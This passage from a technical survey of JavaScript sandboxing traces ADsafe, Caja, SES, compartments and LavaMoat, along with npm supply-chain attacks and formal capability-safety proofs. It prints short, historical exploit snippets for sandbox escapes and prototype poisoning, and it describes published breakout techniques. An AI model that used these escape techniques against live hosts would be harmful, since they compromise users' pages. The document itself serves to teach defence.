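To find out how often this made pages vulnerable, Finifter, Weinberger and Barth, in *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets*, examined popular American websites in May 2009. They modified WebKit, the browser engine used in Safari and Chrome, to record every JavaScript object and the references between them. They then did the following for each site:

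1. Before the site's own code ran, a test script created one of almost every kind of object that ADsafe permits. The browser marked everything an ADsafe script could reach from these objects as vetted.
2. The site loaded. Whenever its code attached an unvetted object to a vetted one, the browser recorded a suspicious link.
3. The researchers read the functions that these links exposed and tried to write a script that would pass ADsafe's checker and use one of them to take over the page.

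The researchers started with the 100 most visited sites and left out nine adult sites and one duplicate. Of the remaining 90, 53 (59%) had at least one suspicious link, and they wrote working attacks for 33 (37%). The average was about 16 links per site, and only one site with 20 or more resisted attack.

The magazine site people.com had only one suspicious link. It had added a method, `right`, that returns the last few characters of a string. If the caller asks for more characters than the string has, the method simply returns `this`. The attack takes two lines:

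```
var f = "Hello".right;
f(100).setTimeout("... attack code ...", 0);
```

The second line calls `f` as a plain function, so `this` is the global object, and `right` returns it. The guest then uses the global object's `setTimeout` to run any code. An attack on Twitter was even simpler because Twitter used the Prototype library, which gave every string a method that runs any scripts in the string's text.

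The study shows how many sites would have been open to attack if they had displayed a malicious advertisement that ADsafe had approved, but not whether anyone attacked them. The true number of vulnerable sites may be higher, since the researchers could have missed some weaknesses. ADsafe's documentation promised safety on "any web page", but it also told publishers not to add dangerous methods to the built-ins, and many ordinary pages clearly did.

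Finifter and colleagues proposed a fix, Blancura, that replaces the list of forbidden names with a list of permitted ones. Each guest must begin every property name with its own prefix, as in `obj.BLANCURA_GUEST1_foo`. The guest can't reach `right`, because the host never defined it under that prefix. Blancura adds prefixed copies of safe built-in methods. The change to ADsafe's checker took 43 lines. A gap remains because JavaScript calls some methods, such as `toString`, without the script naming them. Among the 90 sites, only Facebook had replaced one of these, and its version was harmless.

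### What Caja cost and who used it

Caja could use a list of permitted names without requiring prefixes, since it checked each property access as the program ran. Finifter and colleagues measured how much these checks slowed programs in Firefox 3.5, using small tests that only read or wrote properties. They also tested Microsoft's Web Sandbox, which rewrites scripts in a similar way.

| | Extra time to read | Extra time to write |
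|---|---|---|
| Cajita | 21% | 20% |
| Valija | 1,493% | 1,000% |
| Microsoft Web Sandbox | 1,217% | 634% |

Reading a property in Valija therefore took about 16 times as long as in ordinary JavaScript. Valija and Web Sandbox called a function for each check, which prevented the browser from fully optimising the code. Cajita inserted each check directly into the script, which was much faster but made the script longer. Finifter and colleagues did not measure how much longer, but the translated weather gadget above is about three times as long as the original, even with its checks written as function calls. The timings probably overstate how much a typical application slowed down, because real applications do more than access properties.

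Google used Caja in iGoogle, Orkut, Google Sites and Blogspot, among other products, and in Apps Script, where it confined users' scripts. The Caja team also built a demonstration for Google Wave, a shared-document system, in which a document could contain a live program that itself contained more documents. Google cancelled Wave two days after the team showed the demonstration. Yahoo, MySpace and PayPal also used Caja for their application platforms, and Apache Shindig, an open-source program for hosting such applications, included it.

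Van Acker and Sabelfeld report that Yahoo and MySpace later stopped using Caja, and that PayPal apparently did too. They could not establish why, but mention a common opinion that developers found Caja too restrictive and expected to use all of JavaScript. Facebook had a similar experience with its own rewriting system, FBJS. Researchers broke out of it twice, once by redefining the functions that performed its checks, and developers complained that FBJS was unreliable. In August 2010 Facebook announced that it would move applications into iframes, and by the end of 2012 it had removed FBJS.

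### Moving the checks into JavaScript

Meanwhile, Miller worked with the JavaScript standards committee to move some of Caja's work into the language itself. ECMAScript 5 added `Object.freeze`, which *Google Caja* credits directly to Miller's advocacy. It also added strict mode, in which `this` is `undefined` in a plain function call, `with` is forbidden, and a checker can tell from the source code which variable each name refers to. ECMAScript 6 added proxies and weak maps, which Nagra and Samuel had wanted for the virtual document.

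Strict mode protects only functions whose authors choose it. The `right` method on people.com would still return the global object to a guest written in strict mode, because `right` itself is not strict.

Nagra and Samuel expected that ECMAScript 5 would let the cajoler check code rather than translate it, and insert code only where a program loaded more code as it ran. By 2013, Caja could run without rewriting scripts on a server if the browser supported strict mode correctly. Instead, a library called SES confined the guest inside the browser. This mode loaded 387 kilobytes of compressed code into the guest's frame, although Reid said running the code took more time than loading it.

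### How guests could break out

Reid published security advisories for Caja in 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to the index of the project's mailing list, *Google Caja Discuss*. The known flaws fall into several classes, and the most serious came from changes in JavaScript itself. Browsers had added an `import` expression and new kinds of function that could run code from text. SES didn't recognise them, so a guest could use them to run arbitrary code. Reid (2017) called this a complete breach in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*. Caja went back to parsing and rewriting every script to reject syntax it didn't recognise. The designers had described this danger from new language features in 2008, and the remedy followed Blancura's principle of permitting only what is known to be safe.

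Another flaw came from JavaScript letting programmers write letters as numeric codes. `\u0077indow` means `window`, but Caja treated it as a different name and let it through. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could have used this to plant a script in a Google Docs document. Google released a fix after two weeks, but Bentkowski, the researcher who had found the flaw, got around the fix with a newer way of writing the same letter, `\u{77}`. Google fixed that too, but forgot to update the copy of Caja on one of its demonstration pages.

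Caja's handling of HTML also had flaws. It renamed elements it didn't allow, so `<title>` became `<caja-v-title>` and had no effect on the page. But browsers treat the contents of some elements as plain text, and renaming such an element makes the browser read its contents as HTML. A guest could hide forbidden HTML inside such an element, and Caja would pass it on unfiltered. In *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*, Reid (2019) described this as a complete breach of the virtual document.

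Taming errors affected only hosts that used particular features. For example, Caja's wrapper for a Google function that loads other libraries didn't check its arguments properly. According to *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31* (Reid, 2016), a guest could use the wrapper to call any function reachable from the host's global object, but not pass arguments to it.

Caja's security also depended on the browser. Mozilla (2015) reported a Firefox bug that let code add properties to objects after Caja had blocked such additions. Caja's own code was not at fault, and Mozilla fixed the bug in Firefox 36.

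These failures occurred where Caja's model of JavaScript, HTML or the browser differed from what the browser did. No guest in these cases got past a correctly working check on references. Caja's model needed constant revision, because browsers changed every few weeks and Caja had to imitate so much of their behavior.

### Why Google archived it

In January 2020 a developer asked whether Caja could handle a page with about 20 components from outside suppliers. In the reply, recorded in *Caja performance recommendations* (Power, 2020), Reid advised against using Caja for anything new and recommended sandboxed iframes, which browsers supported natively by then, as more robust and efficient. Reid also said that SES slowed JavaScript significantly, and Miller replied that its overhead was negligible, but neither gave measurements.

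Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021 and ended all maintenance, including security fixes. Google said that nobody had kept Caja up to date with research on web security, and that its engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities as a result. It advised people using Caja to sanitize HTML and CSS to switch to Closure, another Google toolkit.

Neither recommendation replaced everything Caja did. Closure's sanitizers don't run untrusted scripts, and Reid recommended iframes particularly for components that don't interact closely with the host's code. For a host and guest that need to share objects, Miller pointed to a version of SES that the company Agoric had rebuilt for modern JavaScript.

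## SES and Hardened JavaScript: freezing what all code shares

SES (Secure ECMAScript) is the library that Agoric rebuilt from Caja's. Agoric later changed the name of the language that SES enforces to Hardened JavaScript. Caja typically ran gadgets from strangers, but Agoric's users worry mostly about code they chose to install. Van Cutsem quotes a 2018 estimate that 97% of the code in a modern web application comes from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. All of it normally runs in one environment, with the application's full access.

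### Two attacks on the shared log

In the log example, Alice should only write and Bob should only read. Suppose the application's author gives both of them the whole log and freezes nothing. Bob's module can then contain this line:

```
log.write = () => {};
```

Alice and Bob refer to the same object, so the next time Alice calls `log.write`, Bob's function runs and the log records nothing. Giving Bob only the `reader` facet prevents this, but if two modules share an unfrozen facet, each can still alter it in ways that harm the other.

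The second attack works even if Bob has no reference to the log at all:

```
let stolen;
Array.prototype.push = function (entry) { stolen = this; };
```

The log stores each entry by calling `entries.push(entry)`. That array gets its `push` method from `Array.prototype`, so the log's own code now calls Bob's function. JavaScript passes the array as `this`, which gives Bob `entries`, the private array the closure was supposed to hide. Facets don't help, because Bob doesn't get the array through them.

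### lockdown and harden

Hardened JavaScript prevents the second attack with a function called `lockdown`, which the application calls once, before it loads any code it doesn't trust. `lockdown` freezes the primordials, the built-in objects such as `Array.prototype` that all code shares. Bob's assignment to `push` then throws an exception.

Some built-ins can expose information or access even when frozen, so `lockdown` also changes how several of them behave. The documentation for Endo's *SES* package lists the main changes. Regular expressions lose an outdated method, `compile`. Text comparison no longer reveals the computer's language setting. In Chrome and Firefox, code can't read an error's stack trace, which may contain file paths, though the console still shows it to the developer. The `constructor` property that led from any function to `Function`, one of the routes Caja had to block,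 now leads to a dummy that only throws exceptions.

The first attack needs a different fix, because `lockdown` doesn't freeze objects the application creates later. JavaScript's `Object.freeze` would stop Bob from assigning to `log.write`, but it freezes only the object itself. Functions are objects too, and Van Cutsem points out that Bob could still attach a new `apply` method to the `write` function. If the log is an instance of a class, its methods are on a separate prototype, which stays writable.

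`harden` follows every property and prototype from the object it receives and freezes everything it finds, but it can't reach variables inside a closure. In `makeLog`, `entries` is such a variable, so the log still accepts messages after `harden` has frozen both facets. In the class version, `entries` was a property, so `harden(log)` would freeze the array and the next call to `write` would fail. A hardened object is therefore tamper-proof, though its state can still change, and its methods can still do anything its author wrote into them.

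Freezing a `Map` or `Set`, JavaScript's built-in collections, doesn't prevent code from changing its contents. Two modules that share a hardened `Map` can still use it to pass references to each other.

### Compartments

After `lockdown`, Bob can't corrupt the built-ins, but he can still use whatever powerful functions the environment offers. In Van Cutsem's example, Bob's module imports the file system, reads `secrets.json` and prints the application's keys. A compartment takes that access away:

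```
const c = new Compartment({
  globals: { log: reader },
  __options__: true
});
c.evaluate(bobSource);
```

(The `__options__` line is a temporary marker for a change in the argument format.) Bob's code gets its own global object, which contains the language's standard built-ins and `log`. The code has no `fetch` for making network requests and no way to open a file. The set of globals serves the same purpose as the references that E's loader takes and Caja's imports object.

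Compartments also lack the working clock and random number generator that Caja allowed, because guests could use them to leak information. A host can give either one to a compartment that needs it, but the Hardened JavaScript website advises giving timers to only one party per process and keeping no secrets in that process.

All compartments share one frozen set of primordials, so an array from one compartment passes the test `instanceof Array` in another. The test fails for arrays passed between iframes, because each iframe has its own set, and libraries that rely on such tests malfunction. Each compartment still has its own `eval` and `Function`, and code that a guest creates with them runs inside that guest's compartment.

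According to Endo's documentation, a guest in a new compartment starts with access to one mutable object, its own global object, and can't change the primordials, perform input or output, or measure time. It can still run forever and use up memory, as in E, and in Safari's engine it may also be able to read the stack. These claims cover a guest that has received nothing, which Endo calls a glorified calculator. Once the host adds objects, it has to preserve the guarantees itself. If two guests share a compartment, for example, the host must also freeze the compartment's global object. The documentation's sample code for this misspells the property `globalThis` as `globaThis`. JavaScript treats the misspelled property as `undefined`, so a programmer who copied the line would freeze nothing and see no error.

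### Running a guest without help from the engine

No major browser has compartments built in, so SES has to build them from older parts of the language. JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code, but it would give a guest far too much access either way it is called. If a program calls `eval` directly by name, the new code can access all the local variables around the call, and if the program calls it under another name, the new code can access the real global object.

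Warner (2019), in *Realms-shim Security Updates*, describes the solution, which its authors call the "eight magic lines". In simplified form:

```
with (scope) {
  return function () {
    "use strict";
    return eval(arguments[0]);
  };
}
```

1. `scope` is a proxy that the library controls. Inside a `with` block, JavaScript looks up a name as a property of the given object before it tries the scopes outside.
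2. The library passes the guest's text to the inner function, which runs it with a direct `eval`. The guest can see the scope around that call, and the only things in it are the `with` block and an argument list.
3. When the guest mentions `fetch`, the lookup goes to the proxy. The proxy answers from the compartment's own global object, where `fetch` doesn't exist.
4. The word `eval` in the inner function goes through the proxy too. JavaScript performs a direct `eval` only if it finds the original function under that name, so the proxy must return the original the first time and a safe replacement from then on.

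Caja rejected `with` because it obscures what a name refers to, and SES uses it for the same reason. The engine runs the guest's code as written, without the checks at every property access that made Valija slow. The design company Figma used this evaluator for plug-ins and found that they ran as fast as ordinary JavaScript and worked with the browser's debugger.

### What freezing breaks

Most existing packages run unchanged after `lockdown`. Endo keeps a list of those that don't, and nearly all of them fail at an assignment of this kind:

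```
"use strict";
Object.freeze(Object.prototype);
const city = { name: "Oslo" };
city.toString = () => city.name;   // TypeError
```

The programmer only wants to give `city` its own `toString`, not to change `Object.prototype`. But `city` inherits a method of that name, and JavaScript doesn't let an ordinary assignment override a read-only inherited property. Members of the standards committee call this rule the "override mistake". Code can avoid it by defining the property with `Object.defineProperties`. The Endo project reports that library authors are generally willing to make this change, which also helps when the built-ins are frozen using an option in Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript on servers.

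Some packages change the built-ins, for example to add a new method to an older browser. They have to run before `lockdown`, when they could corrupt anything, so the application's author must trust them completely. Endo counts all JavaScript that runs before `lockdown` as part of the platform.

### LavaMoat: a policy for each package

Few applications would rewrite a thousand packages to receive their access as arguments. LavaMoat, a tool from the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, applies compartments to packages as they are. LavaMoat's *Using Policies* describes the procedure:

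1. The developer runs LavaMoat once to generate a policy. It scans the code of every package the application depends on and writes down which globals, system modules and other packages each one uses.
2. The developer reviews the resulting file, `policy.json`, and writes any corrections in a second file, `policy-override.json`.
3. From then on, LavaMoat calls `lockdown` when the application starts, puts each package in its own compartment, and gives it only what the policy lists.

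Suppose Bob is an npm package. His entry might look like this:

```
"bob": {
  "globals": { "console.log": true, "process.exitCode": "write" },
  "builtin": { "zlib": true },
  "packages": { "bob>text-tools": true }
}
```

The package `bob` may call `console.log` but not the console's other functions, and it may set the program's exit code. It may also import Node.js's built-in compression module and one other package, `text-tools`. The full name `bob>text-tools` records the chain of dependencies leading to that package, so an unrelated package can't gain the same access by taking the same name. The entry doesn't list the file system, so if `bob` tries to import it, the import fails with an error.

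The generated policy records what the packages use today, whether or not they should. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* states that the policy provides no security until somebody has reviewed it, and suggests looking for surprises, such as a text-handling package that has started to make network requests. The restrictions also don't apply to the application's own code.

LavaMoat's policy is a fixed list of permissions, which is what Miller objected to in sandboxes. The list is much more fine-grained than one for a whole application, but a package that needs a single file still gets a function that can read any file. Van Cutsem treats isolating packages as the first step and having them pass each other attenuated objects as the second.

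An entry can also grant more than its author intended. For example, allowing `document.createElement` lets a package reach the real `window`, because the function returns a page element whose properties lead to the document and from there to `window`. Like a caretaker, the policy restricts which functions a package can call but doesn't wrap what they return. Caja closed this route with its virtual document, but LavaMoat has no equivalent. Its backstop, called scuttling, is to copy the globals it needs as the application starts and then destroy as many of the originals as it can, which leaves little for a package that does reach `window`.

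### Event-stream and Shai-Hulud

In September 2018, a new maintainer of event-stream, a package with about two million downloads a week, added a dependency called flatmap-stream. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that flatmap-stream contained encrypted code that could be decrypted only inside the project for Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. When a Copay developer built a release, this code wrote more code into another package's file, and the build included that file in the wallet. On users' devices, the added code looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. Copay shipped the malicious code in versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0.

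Agoric's *POLA Would Have Prevented the Event-Stream Incident* calls the attack "entirely preventable" by least authority. That seems right, provided Copay had run its build under a policy like LavaMoat's. The new package, flatmap-stream, would have needed its own policy entry, and a reviewer would have had good reason to ask why a stream-processing helper needed to write files. Encryption would have hidden the code from the scan that generates the policy, but the policy would then not have granted the access that the hidden code needed.

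Protecting only the finished wallet would have helped much less, because by then the malicious code was part of a different package and would have had that package's access. LavaMoat also adds its browser compartments to the application during the build, because browsers' security settings often forbid `eval`, so an attacker who can rewrite files at that stage can rewrite the compartments too. MetaMask uses LavaMoat both for its build and in the running wallet.

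According to NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet*, the Shai-Hulud worm that spread through npm in September 2025 instead ran from post-install scripts, which are commands that npm runs when a developer installs a package. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the worm compromised more than 500 packages and searched developers' machines for access tokens to GitHub and to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

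Compartments couldn't have stopped this, because an install script runs as an ordinary program with all of the developer's authority, before the application has started. *Mitigating Postinstall Attacks like the Shai‐Hulud Worm* (Kowal, 2025), from the Endo project, advises turning install scripts off. LavaMoat has a separate tool, `allow-scripts`, that blocks every install script except those of packages the developer has approved, and its instructions say to set up this tool first. It would have blocked Shai-Hulud except where the worm had infected an approved package. It would also have worked against the second wave in November 2025, which ran before installation instead of after.

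Attackers have since begun to adapt. NodeSource reports that Miasma, a worm first seen in June 2026, doesn't declare a post-install script. According to OX Security's *npm is fighting the right war with the wrong weapons*, npm's owner GitHub announced that version 12 of the npm program, expected in July 2026, would no longer run install scripts automatically. Van Cutsem expects such defences to push attackers towards code that runs when an application imports a package, which would make compartments more important.

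In one such attack, somebody published a version of chalk, a popular package, that replaced the browser's `fetch` function and redirected cryptocurrency payments. Obici, in *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, ran it under a LavaMoat policy generated from the previous, clean version. That policy let chalk read two facts about the browser and nothing else. The malware failed at its first important step because it couldn't redefine `fetch`.

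Obici's test is too limited to support the conclusion that malware in a dependency "cannot compromise the application", because it involved one piece of malware whose author had not planned for LavaMoat. Obici reports in the same article that OtterSec, Obici's company, found ways around LavaMoat's protections in late 2024 when it audited the version for Webpack, a tool that packages code for browsers. Obici also warns against generating a policy while a malicious package is installed, because the new policy will allow whatever the malware uses. Developers are most likely to make this mistake when an update brings in malware, because they regenerate policies when they update packages.

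### Who uses it

MetaMask also runs Snaps, plug-ins from outside developers, in Hardened JavaScript. In Weizman's example from the wallet itself, LavaMoat gives the package `textarea-caret` only a handful of functions, most of them for working with the page. Before LavaMoat, an attacker who took over the package could have run code with the wallet's full privileges. Page functions can lead back to `window`, however, and Weizman argues for a second line of defence in case an attacker gets past LavaMoat.

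Agoric confines smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital assets on a blockchain. Moddable makes software for small devices and uses compartments to run scripts that the devices' owners write. Van Cutsem lists Salesforce among the companies that isolate modules with Hardened JavaScript, but describes its Lightning platform as using membranes together with realms, an older design in which each guest has its own set of primordials. Salesforce engineers have helped write the proposals for both designs.

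### The breakouts of 2019

A realm is a JavaScript environment with its own set of primordials. The earlier version of SES created a second realm, froze everything in it, and ran guests there. The application stayed in the original realm, with unfrozen built-ins and full access to the page or the server. A library called realms-shim created the second realm and contained the eight magic lines. (A shim is a library that provides a proposed language feature before engines support it.)

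On 14 September 2019, a GitHub user, XmiliaH, reported a way to escape the sandbox completely. By 22 September, XmiliaH and Richard Gibson had reported three more complete escapes. In one, a guest could cause an error just as the proxy was about to switch from the real `eval` back to the safe one, which left the real one available. In two others, the guest obtained an object from the original realm and used it to reach that realm's `Object`, one of the unfrozen built-ins that the application relied on. In the fourth, the library's own code relied on a built-in method that the guest had replaced, much as the log relies on `push`. Agoric fixed all four in realms-shim 1.2.0 and SES 0.6.3.

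Figma had recently launched plug-ins that ran in realms-shim, and its *An update on plugin security* (2019) describes how it responded. The company stopped approving new plug-ins on the day of the first report, deployed a patch three days later, and then blocked updates to existing plug-ins. On 25 September it replaced realms-shim with QuickJS, a separate JavaScript engine run in the browser as WebAssembly, a low-level format for compiled programs. Objects in QuickJS have a completely different form in memory, so neither engine can treat the other's objects as its own. The change made some plug-ins slower. Figma checked all published plug-ins and found no evidence that any had used the flaws.

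More reports followed in October. Warner (2019), in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security*, considers whether each of 11 flaws would have mattered in a single realm with all its primordials frozen, and concludes that eight would have been harmless. A guest that obtains an object from outside gains nothing if that object is frozen and leads only to a `Function` that throws exceptions.

Agoric therefore stopped maintaining realms-shim and moved to the present design, in which `lockdown` freezes the application's own realm. The application also has to use the frozen built-ins, so the override mistake affects ordinary packages as well as guests. The benefit is that host and guest can exchange objects without a membrane to keep the two realms' objects separate.

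The remaining three flaws were in the evaluator. One was the error that left the real `eval` exposed. Another came from a bug in Microsoft's Edge browser, which sometimes returned the wrong result when the proxy compared two special property names. Microsoft confirmed the bug but did not treat it as a security problem.

The third came from two maintenance changes at Agoric. One moved the check for dangerous code into a list of steps that the library applied to a guest's text. The other, meant to fix an earlier flaw, changed how the library assembled that list, which let the guest leave the check out. Warner notes that either change alone would have been safe.

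### Two later holes

Professional reviewers spent four weeks on SES in June 2021 and found no vulnerabilities its developers didn't already know about. A joint bug hunt with MetaMask the following month found no critical flaws. Researchers have since reported two serious flaws, both in the evaluator.

The first involved `import(...)`, the expression that had already broken Caja. A proxy can withhold `fetch` because JavaScript has to look up that name, but `import` is syntax and involves no lookup, so SES has to search the guest's code for it before running the code. The search missed one way of writing the expression. *CVE-2023-39532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that a guest with no access at all could then load code through the host. In Node.js, this gave the guest a clear path to running any code, while web pages that already restricted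 where scripts could come from were mostly protected. The developers released patched versions for six series of SES, the newest being version 0.18.7.

The other hole exposed the host's variables. Until version 1.12.0, if neither the compartment nor the real global object had a variable named `foo`, the scope proxy let the lookup continue outwards. This was meant to give a guest that misspelled a name JavaScript's usual error message. GCVE's *GHSA-H9W6-F932-GQ62* (2025) explains that the developers had assumed every top-level variable is a property of the global object, as those declared with `var` are. Variables declared with `let`, `const` or `class` are not, so a guest could read any that the page had declared at the top level of a script.

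A student at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea found the flaw, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025) rates it 7.5 out of 10. The proxy now handles every variable name, so a guest that reads a misspelled variable gets `undefined` instead of an error, which makes such mistakes harder to find.

SES has much less to keep up with than Caja did, because it withholds the page from guest code instead of imitating it. New browser functions pose no threat, because a compartment doesn't include them unless somebody adds them. New syntax is the main difficulty, because SES can't withhold it by name. Endo's guarantees assume that the engine follows the JavaScript standard as of 2021 and adds no syntax that reveals a mutable object, so somebody has to check every later edition of the standard against that assumption.

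But the 2025 flaw involved `let` and `const`, which had been in the standard for about ten years. GCVE lists every version before 1.12.0 as affected, which includes the code that reviewers examined in 2021. The library's developers were wrong about one of JavaScript's basic rules, even though some of them had helped design the language.

### Waiting for the standards committee

Warner argued in 2019 that the lasting fix was to build the feature into JavaScript engines, which determine what each name refers to and don't have to run their checks in a language that guests can tamper with. That requires the agreement of TC39, the committee that standardises JavaScript. Proposals advance from Stage 1, where the committee explores a problem, to Stage 4, where a feature is ready for the standard.

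Compartments reached Stage 1 in April 2020. The proposal's text, *Compartments* (Farias), says that most of the work turned out to be in module loading, the process by which one file of code imports another. In *TC39 Compartments on Matrix*, Kowal (2022) hoped in June 2022 to bring the proposal to Stage 2 by the committee's next meeting, but it didn't reach that stage. The proposal's sponsors, whom TC39 calls champions, divided it into five layers. Its last recorded change was in December 2022.

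Some of the pieces have returned as separate proposals. In July 2025 the committee accepted "Module Import Hook and new Global" at Stage 1 (Gooding, 2025, *TC39 Advances 11 Proposals for Math Precision, Binary APIs, and More*). It would let a program control how modules find each other and give a group of modules its own global object. `lockdown` and `harden` belong to an older proposal. Its champions, who plan to rewrite it, called it "very stale" in the forum thread *What is the current status of SES, tinySES and Jessie?* Van Cutsem's lecture, which cites an article from March 2026, still lists Compartments at Stage 1.

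The related ShadowRealm proposal has come further. It runs code in a fresh environment with its own primordials, like the realms of 2019. Igalia's *Summary of the February 2025 TC39 plenary* (2025) reports that the committee had settled the proposal's open questions and was waiting to see whether browser makers were interested. ShadowRealm would not replace `lockdown`, because the primordials in the new environment are mutable until somebody freezes them.

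Moddable has implemented most of the Compartment proposal directly in its XS engine without waiting for the committee, according to its *XS Compartment* (2022). But XS runs on embedded devices, not in the browsers where MetaMask needs compartments.

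## What has been proved about confined code and wrappers

A proof can cover every program a guest might contain, including attacks that reviewers don't think of. Professional reviewers, for example, missed the flaw in SES that let guests read a page's `let` variables.

Researchers have tried to prove two things. One is that a language confines code, so that a guest can affect only what it reaches through the references it holds. The other is that a particular wrapper, such as a caretaker, enforces its author's policy. Neither is enough alone, because even in a language that confines code, Bob can erase the log if `read` returns the original array. A correct `reader` facet also doesn't help if Bob can open the log's file through a global variable.

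### Capability safety and authority safety

Miller used diagrams of objects and references to argue that "only connectivity begets connectivity". *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, 2010) restated this as a property of running programs that can be proved or disproved for a particular language. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly knew of no earlier proof of this kind for E or Joe-E.

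Their definitions, slightly simplified, use this notation:

- H is the state of memory when a piece of code, t, starts to run.
- An action is a read or a write of one memory location.
- acc(H, t) is the set of actions that t performs.
- auth(H, t) is t's authority. It contains every action t could perform on existing memory, and may contain more.
- A ▷ B means that the actions in A can influence those in B, because A includes a write to some location that B reads.

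Suppose Alice's code, a, runs without an error and leaves memory in a new state, K. Bob's code, b, will run later. A language has authority safety if somebody can define auth so that two rules always hold:

1. Only connectivity begets connectivity. If acc(H, a) ▷ auth(H, b) is false, then auth(K, b) = auth(H, b).
2. No authority amplification. If acc(H, a) ▷ auth(H, b) is true, then auth(K, b) ⊆ auth(H, b) ∪ auth(H, a) ∪ new(H, K), where new(H, K) contains the actions on locations that Alice's code created.

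Alice can change Bob's authority only by writing to something Bob can read. Even then, Bob gains at most what Alice already had or has just created.

Capability safety is a stricter property, which also specifies where authority comes from. Each piece of code t holds a set of capabilities, caps(t). Each capability c points to one location, permits reading it, writing it or both, and carries an authority of its own, cAuth(H, c). In slides for a talk on the paper, Taly lists four conditions:

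1. All access derives from capabilities, so auth(H, t) is the union of cAuth(H, c) over every c in caps(t).
2. cAuth(H, c) contains at most the actions that c itself permits and, if c permits reading, the authority of the capabilities stored at its location.
3. Only connectivity begets connectivity, for each capability separately.
4. No capability's authority is amplified beyond the limit in the second rule above.

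The bound in condition 2 is Miller's TA, the one from the reference graph alone.

Capability safety implies authority safety because Bob's authority is the union of the authority of each capability in his code, and running Alice's code can't change which capabilities his code contains. If her actions influence none of them, Bob's authority stays the same. If her actions influence some of them, each of those gains at most Alice's authority and the new locations, so Bob's authority gains no more than that.

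### Keeping two web components apart

Suppose a host page wants to run gadgets from Alice and Bob without letting Alice's interfere with Bob's. The host can examine memory before either gadget runs, but Bob's gadget will run in state K, which doesn't exist yet. Authority safety makes it enough to check H:

1. The host checks that auth(H, a) ▷ auth(H, b) is false.
2. Alice's gadget runs. Everything it does to existing memory lies within auth(H, a), so it doesn't influence auth(H, b).
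3. By the first rule, auth(K, b) = auth(H, b).
4. Bob's gadget therefore reads nothing that Alice's gadget wrote.

The same steps work for any number of gadgets. The host can also list forbidden actions, such as changing the page's address, and check that no gadget's authority includes them. The theorem covers only gadgets that run once, in a fixed order. Real gadgets also respond to clicks and timers, and Maffeis and colleagues left more general pages to future work.

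The core of Cajita, Caja's stricter dialect, has been proved capability-safe. Google had published no formal specification of Cajita, so the proof uses rules inferred from the code and leaves out many details. It therefore applies to Cajita's design and not to its implementation. It also requires the functions that check property access to obey certain restrictions, such as never returning `eval`. The proof does not cover Valija, the dialect that accepted most existing code.

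They also defined Js, a subset of ECMAScript 3 that keeps `this` and global variables, and proved that it has authority safety. A translator adds a different prefix to each gadget's variable names so that no two gadgets share a variable. What a piece of Js code can reach depends heavily on the state of memory, so the code alone is not a useful guide to its capabilities. Isolation therefore doesn't strictly require an object-capability language. But the proof assumes that the properties of built-in objects are read-only, and ECMAScript 3 programs could not make them read-only.

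Facebook's FBJS shows why that assumption matters. While working on the definitions, Maffeis and colleagues noticed that two Facebook applications could communicate without Facebook's knowledge:

```
({}).toString.channel = "message";     // in one application
var received = ({}).toString.channel;  // in the other
```

Both lines reach the same `toString` function, which all ordinary objects inherit. An application could use the same weakness against the page itself. It could replace a method of another shared function, which Facebook's own code called, to obtain `window` and escape the sandbox.

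### Looking for leaks in an interface

A host also gives guests a library, and a flaw in it can undo the language's protection. Maffeis and colleagues found three such flaws in ADsafe's library, and Douglas Crockford promptly fixed them. One function returned `this` when a guest called it without arguments, the same mistake as in the `right` method on people.com. Another, `dom.text`, returned an object containing real page elements, whose `ownerDocument` property gave access to the whole page.

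The third flaw was in `dom.tag`, which creates a page element of any type except `script`. A guest could pass it this object instead of a string:

```
var o = { toString: function () {
  o.toString = function () { return "script"; };
  return "div";
}};
```

JavaScript converts the object to text each time the library uses it. The library got "div" when it checked the type but "script" when it created the element, which let the guest run any code in the page.

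In 2011 Taly, Erlingsson and others built a tool to find leaks automatically. According to *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, 2016), the tool analyses the code of an interface written in a secure subset of JavaScript and guarantees that the interface never gives a guest a reference to an object marked as internal. A leak like the one in `dom.text` would give a guest such a reference.

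Devriese and colleagues point out that the tool considers only direct references, so someone has to separately verify the objects that guests receive. In Miller's terms, it checks permission but not authority. The example in which Alice copies Bob's messages into the password file would pass the check, because she never gives Bob a reference to the file.

### Trying every possible attacker

In *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (2010), Murray checked wrappers with FDR, a model checker (a program that explores every state a small system can reach). Murray described each object in CSP, a notation for processes that exchange messages, and FDR compared everything the system could do with a specification of what it was allowed to do.

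Nobody knows what an untrusted object's code will be, so Murray gives it every behaviour that the object-capability rules permit. Such an object starts with some capabilities and data, and at any moment it may do any of the following:

- send a message to any object it has a capability for, including anything it holds
- receive a message and keep whatever capabilities and data came with it
- stop.

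A real attacker can do only some of what the most general object can do, so a pattern that withstands that object withstands every attacker the model can represent. To model a trusted object, Murray removes the behaviours that its author promises to avoid. In the simplest example, Alice and Bob are completely untrusted, and each has a capability only to itself. FDR confirms that neither can ever send the other a message.

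Murray applied the method to sealers, revocable membranes and other patterns. FDR found flaws that arise when an object receives a second call before it has finished the first, because the object it called has called back or another thread has interrupted. Such flaws are easy to miss when reading code. The membrane met a weaker specification for revocation with several threads than with one, so a pattern proved safe in one language may need another check before it is used in a different one. Murray also examined a data diode, which passes information in one direction like Cassie's channel, and detected covert channels in it.

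FDR can handle only small systems. To cover larger ones, Murray uses one untrusted object to represent a group of them, and applies a theorem about programs that pass data along without examining it. FDR also can't check some properties directly. To show that a caller eventually gets an answer, for example, Murray had to test stronger conditions that imply it.

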